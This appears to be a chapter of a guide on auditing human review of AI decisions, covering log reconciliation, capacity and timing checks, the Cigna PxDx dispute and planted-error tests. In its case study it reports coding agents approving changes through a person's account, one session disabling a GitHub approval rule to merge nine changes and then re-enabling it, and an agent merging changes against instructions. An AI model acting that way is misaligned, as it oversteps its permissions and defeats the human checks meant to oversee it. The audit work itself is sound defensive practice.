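*Reconciliation* means comparing two records in both directions to find entries missing from either one. Tracing entries from the outside record to the log tests completeness, since a letter with no log entry reveals a decision that the log left out. Tracing entries from the log to the outside record tests occurrence, since a logged decision with no letter or payment may never have taken effect.

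The two records must share enough detail for the auditor to match their entries. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between whether an action appears in a log and whether the log has enough fields to reconstruct it. For example, a log might contain an entry for every database query but not the query's content or result. If the agency's log contained only "decision issued, 14:02", the auditor could only compare daily totals with the contractor's. Equal totals can hide errors, because 50 missing decisions and 50 invented ones cancel out. She needs a claim number in both records, and ideally the outcome and amount too.

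With two suitable records, the work goes as follows:

1. Write down the matching rule and the acceptable exceptions before opening either file. Letters posted in the first days of the next month are one likely exception, and reprints of damaged letters are another.
2. Obtain complete exports for the whole period, with a few extra days at each end.
3. Match entries one to one. A single letter must not vouch for two logged decisions, which was the weakness that the repeated sentences exploited in the *Hearsay* study.
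4. List everything left over on each side, apply the exceptions, and investigate the rest.
5. Test the procedure itself. Deleting 50 random entries from a copy of the log shows whether the comparison finds them, and matching the log against the wrong month's letters should produce failures almost everywhere.

In the invented agency, the auditor needs two outside records, because a refusal leads to a letter but no payment, and some increases in benefit lead to a payment but no letter. She combines the bank's and the postal contractor's records by claim number and date, counting a decision once if it produced both a payment and a letter. After removing reprints and letters from other months, she finds 104,000 decisions that took effect during the 20 working days. These include all 100,000 decisions in the log and 4,000 that have no log entry.

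Before she adds these to the denominator, she has to show that they were the AI system's decisions. Staff may have made some of them without it, and a shared account would leave the matter open, as it did for the unlogged email in Zhao's example. Here the instructions to print or pay all came from an account that only the AI system uses. The agency's own formula now gives:

reported review rate = 90,000 ÷ 104,000 = 86.5%

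The agency's records no longer support the 90% figure on the worksheet, but they don't yet contradict it, because caseworkers could have reviewed some of the 4,000 claims without leaving a log entry. If they had properly reviewed 3,080 of them, and all 90,000 logged reviews were sound, the true rate would still be 89.5%, which rounds to 90%. To rule this out, the auditor has to show that at least 921 of the 4,000 had no review. The workflow software's queue records may be enough, since a claim that never entered a queue probably never reached a caseworker. As with any missing approval, a missing queue entry is evidence only if the records are complete for the month.

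She should also find out what the missing decisions have in common. For example, if the AI system logs each claim when it enters the queue, claims that skip the queue are not logged, and the decisions missing from the denominator are the ones nobody reviewed. A random software fault would be less worrying because it would lose reviewed and unreviewed decisions alike.

The 86.5% figure still assumes that all 90,000 logged reviews took place. Letters and payments can't show whether they did, because the postal contractor handles a refusal the same way whether or not a caseworker has read the file.

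## Establishing that the reviewer was a person

Each of the agency's 90,000 logged reviews consists of a caseworker's account name, a time and the status "reviewed". A program's command can leave the same entry as a person's click, so an entry doesn't prove that the caseworker reviewed the claim at that time. The account name shows only whose credentials the software accepted. Any program that has a caseworker's password, or that runs in a browser where she has already signed in, can act under her name. The time shows when a request arrived, and the status shows what kind of request it was.

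A log written by a separate system does not establish that the reviewer was a person. At Manji's startup, GitHub recorded approvals independently of the coding agents, but its records still could not show who had decided.

### What the startup's transcripts revealed

The startup, Bashi AI, was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a company protects its clients' data. It planned to use its approval rule as evidence that a second person reviewed each code change. The team was Manji and two engineers. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, which used his GitHub account because no agent had its own.

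The study covers the 786 changes that the team merged into another version of the code between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji compared GitHub's records with the transcripts of his agents' sessions, which include the commands they ran. He searched the transcripts for commands that approved or merged a change and matched each one to the GitHub event that followed. He allowed up to ten minutes between a direct command and the event, and up to four hours for a script that waited for software tests. A hand check of 30 random matches found one error.

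Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so only those from 14 September onward survive. They cover the whole period since 28 September, when the team began working under the approval rule. In that period, Manji's account approved 86 of his colleagues' changes, and agent sessions submitted all 86 approvals. Sessions also issued 262 of the account's 317 merges and set another 24 to merge automatically.

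Manji had intended the process to work this way. One session was assigned to review an engineer's change, check that the tests had passed and submit the approval through Manji's account. He decided some of these approvals himself and left others to sessions he had told to review critically, but he kept no record of which were which. The transcripts don't distinguish the two kinds, because they show that an agent ran the command but not who decided to approve the change.

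Whether approvals like these make the startup's review rate wrong depends on the exact claim. If the claim is that a person submitted each approval, it is false for at least 71 of the 263 changes since 3 October, and the true share is at most 73%. If the claim is that a person decided whether to approve each change, the records don't show whether it is true for any of the 263. The other 192 changes had approvals from the engineers' accounts, and Manji had no transcripts from their computers. One engineer told him that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, and that the engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided what to post.

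Manji was studying his own company. He directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and managed both engineers he questioned. Claude helped with the analysis and the writing. Manji won't release the transcripts, so nobody outside the company can repeat the matching, and no auditor has assessed the evidence. But the main finding is awkward for a company that is about to be audited, which makes it more believable. It comes from three people over less than three weeks, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere.

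### Counting human reviews of code

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 changes that AI agents had proposed in popular GitHub projects. Only 15.9% showed any human participation. About 61% had no recorded review, and AI agents alone had reviewed the other 23%.

People may have read many of the changes in the 61% without leaving a comment. The study counts every change without comments as unreviewed, because its data don't show silent reviews. But it also counts some comments as human review that involved little or no reviewing, such as a bare "looks good to me". Of the comments from people, 28% were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix something. The choice of projects also matters, because in projects with both agent-written and human-written changes, 30.1% of the agent-written changes showed human participation,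 compared with 30.8% of the human-written ones. So the 15.9% doesn't show that people avoid reviewing AI-written code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of changes that received a human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

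Nearly all of the decline was in reviews with a written comment, which fell from about 39% of changes to 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed at about 50% of changes, so they grew from just over half of all human reviews to about three quarters. If He and colleagues had ignored approvals without a comment, as Duma did, the company's final human review rate would have been about 21% instead of 68%. An organisation that publishes a human review rate should state whether it counts these approvals.

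The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit its developers' spending on it, so other companies may not see the same decline. Its AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other comparable changes by the same developer in the same month. The growing volume of work and the company's decision to automate reviews are therefore more plausible causes of the decline than reluctance to read what AI had written.

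The review rate can also hold steady while reviewers comment less. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of changes without detected AI use in open-source AI projects, roughly the same share as in early 2024, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by about half. The review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with detected AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor.

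All these figures depend on how the researchers decided which accounts belonged to people. He et al. looked for automated accounts by their names, email addresses and behavior. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, a study of 29,585 changes, Chung and Hassan (2026) classified an account as human unless GitHub labelled it a bot or its name contained one of seven words, such as "bot" or "claude". They report that this rule was wrong for 0.36% of events, but they tested it against GitHub's own labels, which mark a person's account as a user's even when an agent is operating it. The rule would presumably have counted the merges that Manji's sessions made as human.

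Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified AI reviews by searching for phrases and links that AI products leave in their posts. They found 248,641 agent-written changes that an AI product had reviewed. This method works for agents that sign their comments, but it would miss a silent approval made through a person's account. By the end of He's study, silent approvals made up most of the human reviews at the company.

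### Keeping the AI system out of staff accounts

An auditor should first find out whether the AI system can use a caseworker's account. The agency should give the system its own account and block its access to caseworkers' passwords and signed-in sessions. Reviews made under the system's account can then be identified as not human.

Giving an agent its own account is not enough if that account's approvals still count. On GitHub, the permission that lets an agent propose changes also lets it submit reviews. Manji recommends a rule that accepts approvals only from listed people and that only people can change. At his startup, agents could change the rules. On 25 September, one session switched off the approval rule for administrators, and it and its helpers merged nine changes before switching the rule back on. In August, an agent had merged two changes despite explicit instructions to do research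 and take no action.

The agency therefore needs to make the AI system unable to approve claims, not just tell it to leave approvals to staff. The auditor can ask the agency to create a dummy claim and try to approve it from the AI system's account. If the attempt succeeds, the auditor should examine the logged reviews much more closely.

She should also ask for the system's command history early, before routine deletion removes it. The history could show approvals that the system submitted through caseworkers' accounts, as the transcripts did at the startup. A history with no such commands is weaker evidence, since the AI system may have written it.

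Giving agents separate identities does not prevent a caseworker from running an agent on her own computer under her own name. Separate identities are also mostly a recommendation so far, and Manji's agents were still using his account three days after the study's cutoff.

### Tying an approval to one decision

In Zhao's email example, a permission counts as an approval only if it is for the specific recipient and attachment and comes from a server that the agent cannot write to. A draft internet standard that Zhao cites also does not accept a confirmation in the agent's own interface as authorization. The firm's policy excludes permissions that an agent obtains on its own behalf.

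The agency could build something similar for benefit decisions. A separate approval service would require the caseworker to sign in, show her the claim and record her approval with the claim number, the outcome, the amount and a hash of the decision letter. The payment and mailing systems would then block any decision without a matching approval. Zhao suggests putting this kind of check at the mail gateway, so that it stops an unapproved email before delivery instead of revealing it a month later.

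The approval has to identify the exact decision because decisions can change after someone approves them. In under three weeks at the startup, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals on 84 of 332 changes because of later edits. Almost all of those changes got a new approval before the merge. If the agency's system recalculates a payment after a caseworker has confirmed it, the old approval should no longer count. A log entry that contains only "claim reviewed" would appear to cover both amounts.

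A log can also record a conditional approval as an unconditional one. One of Manji's engineers approved two changes on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and the changes went through without the fix. A caseworker who would agree to refuse a claim only if the applicant's missing payslip fails to arrive should hold the claim, because software that counts approvals will count hers without the condition in her note.

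An approval bound to a decision does not show what the caseworker understood, or even prove that she was there, because a program in her signed-in browser could press the button. Asking for a fingerprint or a touch of a physical security key at each approval would make that harder but add a few seconds per claim. All of these measures have to be in place before a claim is reviewed, so they can't help with the agency's 90,000 existing entries.

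### Matching reviews to staff records

For past reviews, the auditor can check whether the named caseworker was working at the time. Attendance records, door-badge logs, remote-connection logs and leave records all help, and the agency keeps them for reasons unrelated to AI. A shift schedule is weaker evidence because it shows only who was supposed to work.

This is a form of reconciliation with people's working hours as the second record. In the invented agency, the auditor does it for a random sample:

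1. Draw 400 of the 90,000 logged reviews at random and note the account and time of each.
2. Get the staff records directly from the personnel and building-security teams, for the whole month and for all 30 reviewers.
3. Check that the clocks agree, and whether the log's time is when the caseworker decided or when software saved the entry. An overnight upload can make an afternoon review look like a midnight one.
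4. Look for the caseworker in the attendance records, and for a sign-in under her account in the identity system.
5. Set aside mismatches that overtime, swapped shifts or work from home explains, if there is a record of it.

A mismatch is much stronger evidence than a match. In this agency, the AI system writes the time of each review, so a false entry could easily show a time during the working day. Even if the times were accurate, the check would miss an agent that used a caseworker's account while she was at her desk. The check is best at finding careless errors, such as an overnight job that closes expired claims under the name of the last caseworker assigned to them.

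It also creates a record of where staff were and when, which could be used against them. The auditor needs only a yes or no for each sampled review, and the agency should not be allowed to use the results to discipline staff over attendance.

### Asking the named reviewers

The auditor should then speak to the caseworkers, starting with those whose names appear on the mismatches. Each caseworker has about 3,000 logged reviews for the month, so few will remember a particular claim. But they can say whether any program confirms claims for them, whether anyone else knows their password, and whether they leave their computers signed in when they go home.

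Manji privately asked each of his two engineers five questions and showed neither the other's answers. They gave ratings of 2 and 3 out of 5 for whether they knew if a colleague or an agent had prepared a change. A caseworker may similarly not know what happens under her account, so a program could have used it even if she denies it. She may also lie, particularly if she broke a rule by sharing her password. Manji acknowledges that his engineers may have softened their criticism because he is their manager, which is a good reason for the agency's managers not to be present when caseworkers are questioned.

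Bodkin and colleagues propose a more demanding interview for companies that use AI to develop AI. Independent auditors would ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without help from AI. They would look for evidence that these people understood the work when they approved it, give no credit for rehearsed answers, and allow for nerves and for speaking a second language. An auditor could ask a caseworker to explain a recent decision in the same way, with the file in front of her. But she may work out the explanation during the interview, so a good answer is better evidence of competence than of a past review.

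After the interviews and the other checks, 40 of the 400 sampled reviews in the invented agency turn out not to have been done by a person on duty. That is 10%, or about 9,000 of the 90,000 logged reviews, which leaves about 81,000. With a sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be from 7% to 13%, so the number left could be roughly 78,000 to 83,000.

The 81,000 decisions are 78% of the 104,000 that took effect, not the published 90%. Even if caseworkers had properly reviewed all 4,000 decisions missing from the log, the rate would be only about 82%, well short of the 89.5% on the worksheet. The auditor can therefore mark the claim as contradicted before checking whether anyone read the files.

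## Measuring the time reviewers spend on each decision

The auditor of the invented agency now has about 81,000 reviews during which the named caseworker was at work. Any of them could still be nominal. But reading a file takes time, and the agency paid for a limited number of working hours, which limits how many reviews could have been substantive. The auditor can calculate that limit without any log.

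### The capacity check

The calculation is a single division:

most reviews that can have been substantive = paid review time ÷ least time a competent review takes

The agency's 30 reviewers worked 20 days and spent five hours a day on reviews, which comes to 180,000 minutes. If a competent review takes at least four minutes, they can have completed at most 45,000. The log lists 90,000, so at least half of the logged reviews were nominal or never happened. To give all 90,000 claims four minutes each, every reviewer would have had to review for ten hours a day. (These figures are invented, like the rest of the example.)

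The auditor can get the paid time from payroll, leave records and staff rosters, none of which the AI system writes. She should include overtime and the hours of anyone borrowed from another team. If she can't tell whether an hour was spent on reviews, she should count it as review time, because the result is more convincing if she resolves every doubt in the agency's favour.

The 45,000 reviews would cover 43% of the 104,000 decisions that took effect, so the verified review rate can now be at most 43%. After the check of staff records, the limit was 78%. The auditor should not subtract the 9,000 reviews that failed the earlier check from the 45,000, because those entries used no reviewer's time and so don't reduce the number of reviews the staff could have done.

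The agency will probably dispute the four-minute minimum, so the auditor can also report the break-even time, which is 180,000 ÷ 90,000, or two minutes. To defend its log, the agency would have to argue that a caseworker can open a claimant's bank statements, weigh them and decide in two minutes on average, all day, with no pause between claims. Readers can judge whether that is plausible even if they don't trust the auditor's minimum.

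Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it. An agency with plenty of staff could pass easily even if its caseworkers confirmed every decision without reading it. A failure also doesn't show which reviews were nominal.

### Setting the minimum

A minimum that the auditor simply guesses won't survive an argument with the agency, so she should measure it:

1. Draw closed claims at random, with a separate sample for each type of claim.
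2. Ask experienced caseworkers to review them under the agency's written policy, with no daily target and without seeing the original outcome.
3. Time each review by stopwatch, including the time that documents take to load.
4. Drop any review whose conclusion the caseworker can't justify from the file.
5. Take a time near the fast end of the rest, such as the one that nine out of ten reviews exceeded.

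Using the average time would give a lower and perhaps more realistic limit on the number of reviews. If careful reviews took six minutes on average, the agency's staff could have done only 30,000. But the agency could reply that its caseworkers had read the easy claims and skipped the hard ones. Using a time near the fast end mostly avoids this objection.

The minimum time will be too low for the team as a whole if the agency picks its quickest caseworkers, and too high if the caseworkers are newly trained. Letting each side choose half of them is a reasonable compromise. The caseworkers will all know they are being timed, which may make some hurry and others slow down.

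### Timing individual decisions

*Decision-time sampling* measures how long reviewers spent on a random sample of cases, or on every case if the timestamps are easy to export. Decision time should start when the caseworker opens the claim, which may have sat in her queue for days, and end when she submits her decision, which may be hours before an overnight job saves the entry. If she leaves a claim to phone the applicant's landlord and returns to it later, the auditor should add together the separate periods she spent on it. The auditor should also ask whether the software loads the next claim in the background, because the timestamp would then show the claim as opened before anyone was looking at it.

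Decision times from the AI system's log are no more reliable than the log's other entries. The document store's record of opened files is a better source for the time a review starts. The workflow software may be able to supply the end time, if it records when a claim leaves the queue.

When only the end times are available, the auditor can use the gaps between one account's successive confirmations. If a caseworker confirmed one claim at 10:02:11 and the next at 10:02:19, the second review lasted at most eight seconds, unless she had already read that file or had several open at once.

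The logged review times also have to fit into caseworkers' paid hours. If caseworkers did all 90,000 reviews one at a time in those hours, the reviews can't have averaged more than two minutes each. If the log shows an average of four minutes, its times or its number of reviews must be wrong, or caseworkers had several claims open at once.

The average can be badly misleading on its own. If 80 reviews took 30 seconds each and 20 took 18 minutes each, the average is four minutes, but only 20 reviews reached the minimum. The auditor needs the distribution, and above all the share of reviews that fall below the minimum for their type of claim. She should also plot the distribution for each caseworker, because a team that looks moderately quick may consist of a few people who read everything and many who read nothing.

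Some patterns in the timestamps deserve a closer look, though each can have an innocent explanation.

| Pattern | How it appears in the data | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | One account confirms dozens of claims in the same second | The caseworker read the files earlier and confirmed them together | Which files she opened beforehand |
| Idle screen | A few very long reviews, often across lunch or overnight | A difficult claim or a long phone call | Whether she did anything in the file during that time |
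| Burst before a deadline | Very short reviews crowd into the last hour before a target falls due | She saved the easiest claims for the end | The types of claim in the burst |
| Even rhythm | Review after review takes almost the same time | The software makes everyone wait before confirming | Whether a program was pressing the button |

Dividing a batch's total review time by the number of claims doesn't show how long the reviewer spent on each one. If a caseworker keeps a batch of 500 claims open for ten minutes and then confirms it, the average is 1.2 seconds per claim, but she may have spent all ten minutes on one worrying file and never looked at the other 499. Time when the screen is idle inflates the average, so the auditor should count only periods with some activity.

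### Sampling random moments

The capacity check relied on the agency's figure of five review hours a day. *Work sampling* tests such a figure without using the AI system's clock. At random moments over several weeks, the auditor records what a reviewer is doing. If reviewers are working on claims at 60% of those moments, they spend roughly 60% of their paid time on claims.

Suppose the agency pays its reviewers for eight hours a day, and the auditor makes 600 observations of what a reviewer is doing at a given moment. She finds them reviewing in 375 observations, or 62.5%, which is equivalent to five hours a day. The 95% margin of error is about four percentage points, or 19 minutes a day, so the limit on substantive reviews would be between about 42,000 and 48,000. This margin assumes that the observations are independent. Checking all 30 people at the same 20 moments would give a less precise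 estimate, because one staff meeting could affect all 30 observations made at that moment.

To collect the data, the auditor need only message the caseworker's phone to ask what she is doing and which claim, if any, she has open. The auditor should pick the times at random, keep them secret and send the messages through a channel that the AI system can't read or change. The auditor can then compare the answers with the log. If a caseworker replied at 10:17 that she was on the phone to a landlord, and the log shows her confirming three claims in that minute, either she was clicking while she talked or something else was using her account.

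People tend to say they were working when they were chatting, so their answers will probably overstate review time. This raises the limit, which favours the agency. Brief unannounced visits at some of the sampled moments would show how large the error is, although watching reviewers in person has its own problems. Work sampling also can't measure past work, so its result applies to the audited month only if staffing and workload were similar then.

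### The Cigna case

The best-known dispute about review times concerns Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. They reported that over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

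The denials went through a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checked whether the diagnosis on a bill was one for which Cigna considered the treatment necessary. If it was not, the claim went to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees told the reporters that medical directors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor described the work as "click and submit" and said that 50 claims took ten seconds, or a fifth of a second each.

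The 1.2-second average came from internal company documents, but the article does not include the calculation or define when timing began. The reporters also saw a spreadsheet that listed how many PxDx cases each medical director had handled, and former Cigna doctors told them that these were all denials. These counts are enough to estimate the most time a director could have spent on each case. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if she had worked 40 eight-hour days and done nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. This estimate relies on the spreadsheet rather than the disputed average, and Cigna did not answer the reporters' detailed questions about its numbers.

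Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them. Its press release that July, *Cigna Healthcare Affirms its Approach to Expediting Physician Payments* (Cigna, 2023), described PxDx as simple code-matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". According to the company, PxDx covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, ran only after patients had received treatment, and paid the vast majority of claims automatically. The company also said that denials through PxDx made up less than 1% of all its claims.

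Cigna has since called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). Its lawyers wrote that medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. But the former executive whose team built PxDx had told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

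The dispute is partly about what counts as a review. An experienced doctor might need only a few seconds to compare two codes with a policy, but the software had already done this. If the doctor had to consider the patient's records, a few seconds could not have been enough. ProPublica reports that Cigna refused to cover one patient's $350 vitamin D test, calling it medically unnecessary, even though the test had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. An outside doctor who read his medical record found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

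Cigna also tracked the speed of reviews outside PxDx and gave each medical director a productivity score. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly* (2024), Rucker and Armstrong examined monthly spreadsheets that listed a "handle time" for each type of case. The handle time was four minutes for a prior authorization, in which a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment in advance. The reporters multiplied each director's cases by their handle times and divided the total by the hours the director worked. The result matched the spreadsheet's score exactly for 87% of the doctors and was within two percentage points for all but one of the others.

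That score is a capacity check on one person. Some doctors scored above 100%, which means they worked faster than the handle times allowed. The invented agency's reviewers would score 200%. Cigna told the reporters that their copy of the spreadsheet was inaccurate and that their formula might be too, but did not explain how. The company described the handle time as the average time its doctors took, while Debby Day, a former medical director, and others understood it as a maximum. An auditor who finds such a figure in an organisation's files needs to know whether it is an average or a maximum. Neither is the minimum time that a capacity check requires.

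Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. Cigna (2025) formally admits using PxDx to help determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denies that PxDx is an algorithm. On 31 March 2025, the judge dismissed the patients' main claim, for benefits under their health plans. He allowed two other claims to continue, one for breach of Cigna's duties to plan members and one under California's unfair competition law.

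He also dismissed three of the six plaintiffs. According to InsuranceNewsNet, he accepted Cigna's argument that they lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Patients can hardly tell which process produced a letter with a doctor's signature, so they depend on the insurer's records even to show that the case concerns them. A fourth plaintiff left the case in August 2026 (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026).

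By then, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had begun to question its staff under oath, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the two remaining plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent a class of 3 million people. The trial is set for 30 November 2027, and a similar case is under way in Connecticut. No court has yet decided how long Cigna's doctors spent on these claims or whether that was long enough.

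The California plaintiffs rely on section 1367.01(e) of the state's Health and Safety Code, which they read as requiring licensed physicians, not computers, to decide whether care is medically necessary. But a rule about who must decide doesn't establish how much time the decision needs. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with that state's law, which requires them to be objective and flexible. By July 2023, California's insurance department was coordinating an inquiry with other states, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). In April 2025, the insurance broker NFP noted that several state legislatures were considering laws on the use of AI in coverage decisions.

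### Fast experts, slow screens and time targets

Cigna's lawyers argue that its medical directors could work efficiently because the coverage policies already contained the medical research. This argument has some merit, since a caseworker who has handled thousands of rent claims doesn't need to look up the rules, and some claims are easy.

The effect on the capacity check can be large. Suppose half of the agency's 90,000 logged reviews were simple renewals that needed only one minute each. They would take 45,000 minutes, leaving 135,000 minutes for 33,750 four-minute reviews. The limit would rise from 45,000 reviews to 78,750. The auditor should therefore time each type of claim separately, with experienced people. However, even an experienced caseworker can't know what is in a bank statement she hasn't opened. Under the agency's policy, a quick decision made without opening it doesn't count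 as substantive, even if it is right.

A long review can still be careless. A caseworker can spend six minutes waiting for a slow page or reading the AI system's summary twice. Decision time can therefore rule out a substantive review but can't confirm one, so the share of reviews above the minimum time is only an upper limit on the share that were substantive.

Day told Rucker and Armstrong about a nurse who had recommended refusing an ultrasound of a patient's neck, when the injury was to the hip. Day noticed because she read the file, but another doctor could have spent as long on it and missed the mistake. She also asked her managers how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, and she said nobody would tell her. Appeals would have been an incomplete measure anyway, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. Planted errors, which are known mistakes placed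 among real cases, test more directly whether reviewers notice mistakes.

Measuring review time also changes how reviewers spend it. If the agency announced that only reviews of four minutes or more counted, some caseworkers would leave each claim on the screen until four minutes had passed. The auditor might then see a cluster of reviews just above four minutes, with no activity in the file for most of that time. Blocking the "confirm" button for four minutes would produce the same cluster.

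Speed targets are a more immediate danger. In 2020, Cigna told Day to raise her score to at least 70% or risk losing her job. She described colleagues who pasted in a nurse's wording for a denial and moved on. Cigna called her a disgruntled former employee and said it does not allow rubber-stamping or tie pay to handle times. But Rucker and Armstrong quote a 2019 email in which her manager listed transaction volume among the factors for raises and bonuses.

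An auditor should find out what targets the reviewers had before she interprets their times. It is safest to analyse a past month, when nobody knew the times would matter, and to give managers only team totals. The minimum time should not become a target for individual caseworkers. If the agency wants 90,000 substantive reviews a month at four minutes each, it needs 60 reviewers instead of 30.

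## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

An override rate depends on how often the AI system is wrong as well as on how carefully people check it. The invented agency's log records neither, so the agency can't show how well its reviewers find mistakes by pointing out that they overrode 1,800 of the 90,000 outputs (2%).

### What an override rate can hide

Some overrides correct a wrong output, and others spoil a correct one. Let *p* be the system's error rate (the share of its outputs that are wrong), *s* the catch rate, and *f* the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly override. Then:

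override rate = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

The agency knows only the left side, and very different values on the right can produce 2%. These are two invented possibilities for its 90,000 reviews:

| | Accurate system, attentive reviewers | Inaccurate system, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 1,800 (*p* = 2%) | 13,500 (*p* = 15%) |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 1,710 (*s* = 95%) | 1,350 (*s* = 10%) |
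| Correct outputs overridden | 90 (*f* = 0.1%) | 450 (*f* = 0.6%) |
| All overrides | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Wrong outputs confirmed | 90 | 12,150 |

A change in the override rate over time is just as ambiguous. If the rate falls from 4% to 2%, the system may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking.

The same problem affects the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely than permission prompts. The difference is probably some evidence of that, but plans also give users more to object to. A user may reject a safe plan because she wanted something else, so a higher rejection rate need not mean a higher catch rate. The 97% also excludes prompts that users had switched off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission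 checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Override rates make poor targets too. If the agency told its reviewers to override 5% of outputs, they could reach the target by changing correct ones. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests both "error detection rate" and "override frequency" as performance indicators, but error detection rate is a much safer target.

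### An upper limit on the catch rate

An override rate becomes more useful once the auditor knows the error rate. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual paper on AI in software security, points out that someone who never overrides a machine with a measurable error rate is not reviewing it. Similar reasoning gives a limit when there are some overrides. Reviewers can't have corrected more errors than the number of outputs they overrode, so *ps* is at most the override rate, and therefore:

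catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ *p*

This limit is useful only when there are fewer overrides than errors. If the agency's system were wrong 2% of the time or less, the limit would be 100% or higher.

To estimate *p*, she can use *blind re-review*, in which experienced people decide a sample of past cases again without seeing the first answer. She draws 500 of the agency's 90,000 logged reviews at random, including any that ended in an override. She samples only reviewed claims because the routing rule may send caseworkers the less certain ones, on which the system is probably wrong more often. Caseworkers from another office then decide each claim from the original documents, without seeing the system's recommendation, its summary or the first reviewer's decision. Ghanem argues that people lose their independence from a machine when they see its verdict first, and cites an experiment in which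 people relied on AI less if they had to form their own judgment beforehand.

Two caseworkers should separately make a new decision on each claim. The auditor then compares their decisions with the system's original recommendation, even where a reviewer later changed it. She should count the recommendation as wrong only if both caseworkers reach the same result, it differs from the recommendation, and they can cite the rule or document behind it. If she counted every borderline disagreement as an error, *p* would be too high and the reviewers would look worse than they were.

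In the invented agency, 40 of the 500 outputs are wrong, which gives an error rate *p* of 8% (95% interval 5.9% to 10.7%). Reviewers overrode 2% of outputs, so they caught at most about 2 ÷ 8 = 25% of the errors. Allowing for the uncertainty in *p*, that maximum could be between 19% and 34%. In a month with about 7,200 wrong outputs and only 1,800 overrides, reviewers' accounts confirmed at least 5,400 wrong outputs.

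The safeguard is still inadequate if we exclude the roughly 9,000 logged reviews that were not done by a person on duty. The agency could object that it's unfair to blame caseworkers for those reviews. If all 1,800 overrides came from the other 81,000 reviews, the override rate among them was 2.2%, and the limit rises to 28%.

The auditor can also look up what the original reviewers did with the 40 wrong outputs. This estimates the catch rate directly, but the estimate is rough because the reviewers would have overridden only ten of them even at the 25% limit.

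### Planting errors

Blind re-review is slow and depends on the re-reviewers being right. Planted errors avoid the second problem because the auditor knows the correct answer in advance. But like work sampling, they test only current reviewers, so the result may not apply to the audited month.

Airports have long tested whether security staff catch threats. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the United States aviation authority's plan to insert fictional guns and other items into the X-ray images that staff check. The technique, called *threat image projection*, is now common worldwide. Software typically adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. The screener presses a button if she suspects something, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, she examines the image again with the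 item removed, so the test doesn't hide a real threat.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million projected threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who spotted more projected images also did better in the covert tests, so the images did measure skill at finding real items. But screeners caught only 79% of the covert items, a lower rate than for the projected images. Detection rates for planted items like these can therefore be good for comparing people or periods and still overstate how many real threats are caught.

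These screeners searched for threats themselves, without a machine recommendation, and usually changed position about every 20 minutes. Their results show that people can catch rare items under good conditions, but an auditor can infer little from these results about a caseworker with 150 claims to confirm in a day.

**Keeping the errors realistic.** Some projected threats look fake: a bomb may seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners examine images from an airport's system. Odd angles made threats easier to spot, but they found no clear effect for items that seemed to pass through others. About one image in six had an odd angle, and they estimate that without these angles the airport's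 miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. This distortion is small, but it came from software that had been developed for years.

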